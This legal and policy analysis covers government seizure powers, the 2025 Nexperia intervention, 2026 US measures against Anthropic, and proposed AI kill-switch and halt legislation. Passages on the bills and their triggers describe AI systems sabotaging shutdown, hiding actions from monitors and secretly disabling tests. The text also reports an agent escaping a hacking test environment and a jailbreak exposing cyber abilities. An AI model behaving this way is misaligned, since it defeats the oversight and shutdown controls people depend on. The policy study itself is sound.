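A temporary seizure can also be expensive for the government. During the Second World War it took over coal mines to prevent a strike and left the managers in place, much as Truman later did with steel. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court treated this as a real taking and made the government pay for a loss it had caused, though only about $2,000. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is more relevant to a lab. The Army had run an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the owners, who had no other plant, lost touch with their customers. The Court held that rent for the building and machines was not enough and that the owners could also claim for the customer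 business they had lost. Companies that buy access to an AI model can move to a rival within days, so a lab's owners might get back all their chips and employees and still have a large claim.

Governments can often stop a harmful use of property without paying, so ordering a hazardous model switched off might cost the Treasury nothing. Running the same model as custodian would probably count as a taking and require compensation. Officials might then argue that the model has little market value because nobody may lawfully use it. The owners would reply that the state cannot lower the model's price and then buy it at that price, and courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the coming seizure itself.

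The law on compensation also assumes that the seizure was authorized. Black noted in the steel case that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for property that officials took unlawfully. That doubt was one reason for letting the companies stop the seizure immediately rather than leaving them to sue for damages.

### Nexperia, 2025: a veto and a change of management

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics firms use in enormous numbers. The Chinese group Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Factories in Germany and Britain make the silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that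 about 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan in southern China.

The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia could lose access to the US market if Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, remained Nexperia's chief executive, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September 2025, the United States extended the blacklist to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

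On the same day, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The act, published in the Dutch law gazette, Staatsblad (1952), lets any minister give orders to keep goods available in a war, a threat of war or a related emergency, and it defines goods broadly enough to cover intangible property. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans told parliament that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to his own foreign company. Karremans added that he had not acted on any other country's instructions. He had kept the order secret for twelve days, until others revealed it.

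For up to a year, the minister could veto changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, and he could also reverse decisions already made. Owners could object in court, but Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) reports that an objection did not suspend the order. In a second letter, in November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs said the order made the state a supervisor that could block harmful decisions and did not put it in charge of the company. The letter called reports in much of the press that the state had seized Nexperia wrong. The minister was right on this point, because his order was closer to a stop order than to a conservatorship.

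A court changed Nexperia's management. On 1 October several of the company's own directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes about how companies are run. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and transferred every share but one to an administrator. Just Auto reported that Wingtech later complained to the Dutch Supreme Court that the judges had decided "in a single day" without hearing its side.

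Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of votes, according to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's statement on its February 2026 ruling. The one share it still controls lets it attend shareholder meetings and receive information. The court also says that the minister's order played no role in its decision. Wingtech's suspicion of a link is understandable, because the two events were a day apart and the state joined the case to explain its order. But the judges had their own grounds, including plans to dismiss European managers and a conflict of interest that the company had handled carelessly.

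The court's role is more relevant to AI labs. Nexperia was solvent and earned about $414 million in 2025 before one-off losses. The court acted because it had serious doubts about how the chief executive was running the company, and insiders supplied the evidence. None of the American takeover laws described so far could have been used to take control of a profitable company outside finance on those grounds.

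### The factory that stayed out of reach

On 4 October China began requiring licences for chips leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped making some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. After a trade deal between Washington and Beijing, China started to grant exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a constructive step after a "show of goodwill" from Beijing. Nexperia's only remaining duty was to keep telling him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites.

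Less than a week earlier, he had told The Guardian that he would do it all again. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a Volt party member accepted that he had needed to intervene but compared him to a driver who had floored the accelerator without updating his satnav.

The company remained split after the order was suspended. The Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and it accused the Chinese business of ignoring its instructions. The court's appointees had legal control of the parent, which owned the Chinese companies, but the plant, its managers and the courts that could have enforced the parent's rights were all in China. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts with effect from 1 October 2025, the day of the court's intervention, because it no longer controlled them. It recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for the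 year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). By September 2026 the Dongguan plant was working again with wafers from other suppliers.

Each side then went to court in its own country. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, and that the court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets in August. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia went to court in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business.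 Wingtech says that the fines could reach €300 million, that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

It is hard to see how the court's control will end, since the measures last until the judges decide they are no longer necessary. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials warn that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia at serious risk from other countries' export controls. They are now asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Their worry about export controls is reasonable, but Zhang was suspended because of his conduct, so the case for keeping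 control now extends beyond the original reason for taking it, much as it did at Fannie Mae.

The intervention may still have done more good than harm, though that depends largely on how far Zhang's plans had gone. Karremans argued that without it Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. The European factories are still running, and the company's revenue in 2025 fell by only about 1 per cent. But Nexperia lost the plant that finished most of its chips, and Wingtech wrote down its investment by 8.95 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Nexperia says it is not trying to harm Wingtech shareholders*.

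The location of the assets explains much of the result. Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft after the invasion of Ukraine (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026), and their main assets were stakes in refineries in Germany. A lab with a data centre or research office abroad would be more exposed than Nexperia was. Nexperia's Dongguan plant needed months to find new wafers, but a lab's foreign office could carry on the same day if it had a copy of the weights and enough chips.

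### How the three compare with a bank takeover

| Case | Legal basis | Time to take control | Court review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Banking statutes that list the grounds | One morning | Narrow, and only afterwards | The FDIC sold the bank in 16 days |
| Steel mills | A presidential order | Hours | Full; the Supreme Court ruled after 55 days | Truman returned the mills |
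| AIG | An emergency lending law and the board's consent | One day | A trial ruling nearly seven years later, which an appeals court threw out | AIG survived and the government sold its stake |
| Nexperia | A supply law for the veto, company law for the new management | Two days | A court made the change itself and still supervises it | The court's appointees run the company without its Chinese units |

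Bank law was hardly faster than the improvised methods. Its advantage was that the FDIC, once in control of a bank, had power over contracts, an insurance fund and the freedom to sell. Sawyer could not set wages in the steel mills he had seized. The Federal Reserve had unlimited money for AIG, but its authority to take shares in return was doubtful. The Dutch court had clear authority over Nexperia but no way to enforce it in Dongguan.

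A resolution statute would have fixed the first two problems but not the third. American law cannot make a Chinese court obey a receiver, and even bank regulators depend on foreign counterparts to cooperate when a global bank fails. They arrange much of that cooperation in advance, which would be harder for a technology that governments treat as a strategic weapon.

Owners, on the other hand, may be safer without such a statute. The steel companies kept their mills because no law stopped a judge from ordering Sawyer out, whereas judges can rarely restrain the FDIC or the FHFA. If Congress wrote a takeover law for AI labs on the banking model, owners would know the grounds for a takeover in advance but would probably lose access to the quick injunction that stopped Truman.

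## What the US government did to Anthropic in 2026

The US government used national-security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March it tried to cut the company off from federal work because Anthropic would not let the military use its models without restrictions. In June it made the company withdraw its two most capable models in a single evening. These episodes are the closest American precedents for a takeover of an AI lab, though neither was one, because officials never replaced a manager or took custody of any model weights. Both times, officials relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

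### Two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

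In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon still refused to let a supplier set limits on how it used Claude.

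On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

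Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" on a new contract.

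In a four-page memo that is the government's main account of the risk, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court he added that the company's leaders had wanted officials to phone them for permission whenever they needed an exception to one of the two limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an earlier operation. The problem is real, because a commander cannot depend on software that may refuse an order, and nobody can reliably find hidden refusals by reading a model's weights.

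Anthropic replied that it had no access to the Pentagon's systems and, once it had delivered a model, could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The government offered no evidence against this. Within a week, Michael had stopped claiming that the company might switch Claude off and cited only the risk from future updates. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they use it. The remaining risk was that Anthropic would deliberately sabotage a later version, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that it would.

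### Two designations and two opposite rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about sabotage of military computer systems. The same day, it petitioned the D.C. Circuit over section 4713 of Title 41, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

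Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252, which covers sensitive military systems and gave him no power to order contractors to boycott a company. The government's lawyers had already backed away from the boycott, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

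Anthropic lost one important claim. It had argued, citing the steel seizure case, that no law let the president order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic's brief references to procurement statutes did not prove this. A president has much stronger legal authority to tell agencies what to buy than to have them seize steel mills.

A smaller point in the ruling shows how broad a conservator's protection can be. The Federal Housing Finance Agency was among the agencies that had dropped Claude, so Lin's injunction covers it, except for anything its director does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had argued for this exemption, and Anthropic did not contest it.

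The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He added that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

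The majority read section 4713 as requiring no malice and little access. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law normally requires. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority called this harmless because a response would not have changed his decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

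Henderson has the better argument. Every AI developer trains its own models and decides what they will refuse, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Anthropic differed from other developers because it was in an open dispute over contract terms. Such a dispute is a good reason to buy from another company, but if it also makes a company a security risk, the Pentagon can blacklist any AI supplier that rejects its terms. And if denying a hearing is harmless whenever the official has already decided, the right to a hearing is worth very little.

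On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had not announced whether it would. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the rest of the government may use Claude.

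### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The government never stopped working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations. Press reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

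At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

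The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California much like shipping it abroad. Congress and the Commerce Department developed that rule for things like engineering drawings, where an employer knows who sees them. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and could not sort them by nationality in an evening, so it disabled the models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed to find out their users' nationality.

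The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud supplier. According to Axios' sources, Amazon told officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's cyber abilities. Amazon took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Bessent does not run export controls, and no rule designated him to receive such warnings.

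Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It conceded that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, but said that if recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

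The government had reason for concern. A model that can find flaws so that they can be fixed can also find them for attackers, and Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The company's own cloud supplier told officials that the safeguards on the public version could fail, and they had little time to establish whether the failure was narrow. Lambert (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, called the concern legitimate but thought it did not justify the response, which he attributed partly to political hostility towards Anthropic. He also blamed the company for years of alarming rhetoric and for taking too long to answer the White House's call.

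The order looks excessive on the published evidence, because withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers if other models could do the same thing. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have known more than they told the company. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

### What existing law allows against a lab

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the laws that the government might use on AI developers and concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to create any complete system of oversight. Existing law falls even further short of what a takeover would require.

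| Power | Can it stop a model? | Can it compel work? | Can it transfer management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders, Defense Production Act | Only indirectly, by sending chips elsewhere | Yes, for what the company already sells | No |
| Requisition, Defense Production Act | No, it has lapsed | No | No |
| Plant seizure, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | That is not its purpose | Yes, for military goods | Yes, if the company fails to fill an order |
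| Export controls | Yes, in practice | No | No |
| Emergency economic powers | Partly, by blocking dealings with foreigners | No | No |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Possibly, by closing down computers | No | Possibly, over equipment |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Only in the government work it covers | No | No |

Hegseth's threat in February probably referred to priority orders. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can make a company accept its order and fill it first. But Anthropic was already willing to sell Claude, and the dispute was over the terms. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have said that an unrestricted Claude was not a product it sold and that the two limits were regular terms. The government would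 have answered that the usage policy was only a contract clause and that the model was the same without it. No court has settled this. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act ran only to September 2025, so any use of it now depends on a later extension.

The Defense Production Act once went much further, because its original Title II let the president requisition property for defence. Title II was one of the two seizure laws whose conditions Truman had not met when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Bullock and colleagues note that it is among four titles of the act that have since lapsed.

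The other law from 1952, part of the legislation on the military draft, is still in force as section 3816 of Title 50. If national security requires prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president may place a compulsory order with any company able to produce them. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and have a government agency run it, in return for fair compensation.

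A lab could object that access to a model may not count as "articles or materials", and that a general-purpose model used by millions of civilians is hard to describe as exclusively military. A version built for classified systems would fit that description better. The most troubling part is the trigger, because section 3816 applies when a company won't supply the armed forces, not when its product is out of control. A lab that refused a military order because it thought the use unsafe would be in more danger of seizure than a lab that recklessly released a dangerous model, and the agency that took over would have to produce more of the product.

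Export controls can stop a model quickly but give the government no control over the company. In June, Anthropic kept the weights, and the order as the company described it did not bar its American employees from running the models. It therefore would not have stopped a few American executives from misusing Mythos in secret.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar limit. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could cut a lab off from foreign customers and investors, but it does not let him manage an American company. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets him shut down or take over certain electronic equipment in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think it might cover computers and servers, but that the government is unlikely to use it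 for AI.

### The speed of a bank closure without the procedure

In June the government halted a product with hundreds of millions of users about as fast as California closed Silicon Valley Bank, but the two actions had little else in common. The bank's closure order stated its legal grounds, and the FDIC took over with duties that Congress had defined. Anthropic received a letter without specifics, and no statute defined the danger that justified the halt or named anyone to secure the model. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order from around the same time had rejected a licensing system in favour of voluntary tests before release.

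Improvising has advantages. A working jailbreak of a powerful model can spread in hours, so a government that must first hold a hearing may act too late. Publishing the evidence could also teach the method to attackers. Justice Jackson accepted a similar argument for banks in *Fahey v. Mallonee*.

But that argument only justifies keeping the evidence from the public. Anthropic had to fix the flaw and could hardly do so from a verbal summary. Jackson also relied on the hearing that would follow the seizure. Anthropic had no comparable right to a hearing in June, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary court review of agency action. It could have brought a constitutional claim, but it would have had to guess at the government's reasons.

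Secrecy also makes retaliation hard to rule out. Less than three months before the June letter, a federal judge had suspended this administration's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably punishment for its views. Officials may have acted in June purely out of concern about cyberattacks. They were working with Anthropic on Mythos and lifted the controls within three weeks, which supports that explanation. But without published reasons, nobody outside the government can tell, and other labs could not learn what they had to avoid. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc", and that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

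Even a company with a strong case might not get a ruling in time. Lin acted quickly in March but still took 17 days from the filing of the lawsuit to suspend the government's measures, and the June controls lasted only 18 days.

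## Bills and proposals for halting or taking over an AI developer

The June 2026 order against Anthropic left open what counts as a dangerous model, who may halt one, and for how long. Several bills and proposals would settle those points. Most would let an official or a judge halt a model but leave the company's managers in charge. Fewer would transfer a failed AI company to the state. None would put a solvent lab under new management because its model was dangerous.

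### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would require large AI developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

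The bill has two coverage tests. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude the newest models, because a model released this March earned nothing last year. A court might interpret the test more broadly, and CISA could fix the problem when it updates the definitions each year. The bill would still not cover a lab that kept its best model for its own use.

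A company that the bill covers must be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. CISA must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The company has 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

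- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

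The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident that has already happened. The incident need not have hurt anyone. For example, a coding assistant that secretly disabled a test to pass it might count as out of control. The main limit on the Secretary in such a case is that the order must be proportionate.

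The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn its users, and confirm that it has complied, and CISA verifies this. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The order stays in force during reconsideration, and the bill gives it no expiry date.

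Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A lab with $40 billion of revenue takes in about $110 million a day and could afford to keep paying. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is the stronger sanction against a lab of that size, because managers who disobey a court order can go to prison for contempt.

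The bill would do little about insiders who use a model to seize power. If executives told a model to attack their rivals and it obeyed, it would be pursuing the goal its operator intended, so there might be no covered incident unless the model also hid its actions from a monitoring system.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

On 21 July, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls this the breach behind the bill. The disclosure may have helped the bill win attention, but it does not explain the wording, because a print of the text is dated 13 July.

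Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test, when OpenAI prompted its models to carry out complex attacks to measure their hacking ability and an autonomous agent got out of the test environment. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the two models the agent ran on as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

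OpenAI is large enough for the bill to cover, but the unreleased model probably fails the coverage test on its own because outsiders could not use it and it had earned nothing. An order might therefore apply to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the unreleased model, which is the more capable of the two.

The second difficulty is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI could say that everything the agent did was part of a structured test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agent left that environment when it entered another company's computers. The department has the better argument on red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

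Homeland Security would also have to show which kind of incident this was. Without proof of $100 million in damage, it would probably rely on loss of control. OpenAI had told its models to hack, so it could argue that they were pursuing an intended goal against the wrong target. That defence seems weak, because nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, but resolving the dispute could take weeks. The same doubts affect the 15-day reporting duty, because it applies only to covered incidents.

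Congress could fix most of this by ending the testing exception once a system affects computers or people outside the test, and by extending coverage to models that a company uses only internally. Dangerous behaviour may well appear first in testing, while the developer is still learning what a new model can do.

### Deadlines, reasons and judges

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict their development, release or internal use, but only if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,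 or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on the Secretary's orders. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation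 per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed that clause, a president who seized a lab on those grounds without following the procedure would be acting in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. An official might still avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as export control.

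Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, citing Politico, reports that under the draft only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at the Commerce Department's request. There would have to be an imminent threat of either more than $1 billion in damage or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its creator's control.

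The company has an obvious interest in this rule after the June order, which no judge had approved. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the Kill Switch Act, also wants a court involved early. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let a senior official immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, recall it from service, or order specific safety measures. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ran out. To win, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

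The default under Dodd-Frank is the opposite, and a petition to seize a financial company succeeds if the judge has not ruled within 24 hours. ARI's version gives the government a reason to bring its evidence quickly, but it also gives the company a reason to delay. The fixed period therefore has to be long enough for a judge to understand a technical dispute, and ARI does not say how long it should be.

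The June order against Anthropic would have gone differently under each proposal. No published account describes an attack that used Fable 5, so the Kill Switch Act would probably not have empowered Homeland Security to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could have issued a provisional order that same Friday if it considered the risk catastrophic and too urgent for notice. The controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit, but Anthropic would have had written reasons and a hearing. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to go to court by Monday evening. Under Anthropic's draft, both models would have stayed online until a judge agreed to suspend them.

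Waiting for a judge is risky if attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, but there is no good reason to act without a judge if exploiting it would take weeks. ARI's combination of immediate action and an early court deadline handles both cases best, although "severe harm" needs a definition as specific as the FRONTIER Act's.

Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Its sponsors face a dispute because the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on audits, incident reports and disclosure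 of catastrophic risks. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stronger rules, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

### An FDIC for technology companies

The idea of supervising technology companies the way large banks are supervised is older than these bills. *Systemically Important Technology*, a *Texas Law Review* article summarized on Oxford Law Blogs in 2022, proposes a new legal category modelled on Dodd-Frank's systemically important financial institutions, as well as a Technology Stability Oversight Council, or TechSOC. The proposal mainly aims to keep such companies resilient.

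New Consensus, a progressive think tank, proposes a council of the same name and adds a power to take over companies. Its *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* is a policy report, not a bill, despite the title. It is the closest published proposal to receivership for AI labs, and it starts from the fear that an AI crash would spread to banks and lead to more bailouts.

TechSOC would consist of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, CISA and a new receiver called FDIC-Tech. The council would designate companies as "systemically important technology institutions". It would consider whether hospitals, energy companies, banks or government agencies depend on a company, whether customers could switch to another supplier, how closely the company is tied to the financial system, and how big it is, though New Consensus gives no figures for size.

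A designated company would have to prepare for its conversion, much as a large bank writes a living will. It would keep detailed technical documentation, place its code in escrow and plan how to keep essential services running. If the company were failing or likely to fail, FDIC-Tech would take control, remove the managers and run the business as a temporary "bridge entity". FDIC-Tech could freeze code, data and weights so that nobody could delete or move them. It would also take all the shares and cancel the old owners' stake.

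The company would then become a public institution. A failed lab would turn into a non-profit research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a board drawn from scientists, civil society, government and staff. Academic and non-profit researchers could use its models under safety rules. A failed cloud company would become a public utility and rent out its chips at regulated prices, with discounts for universities and start-ups.

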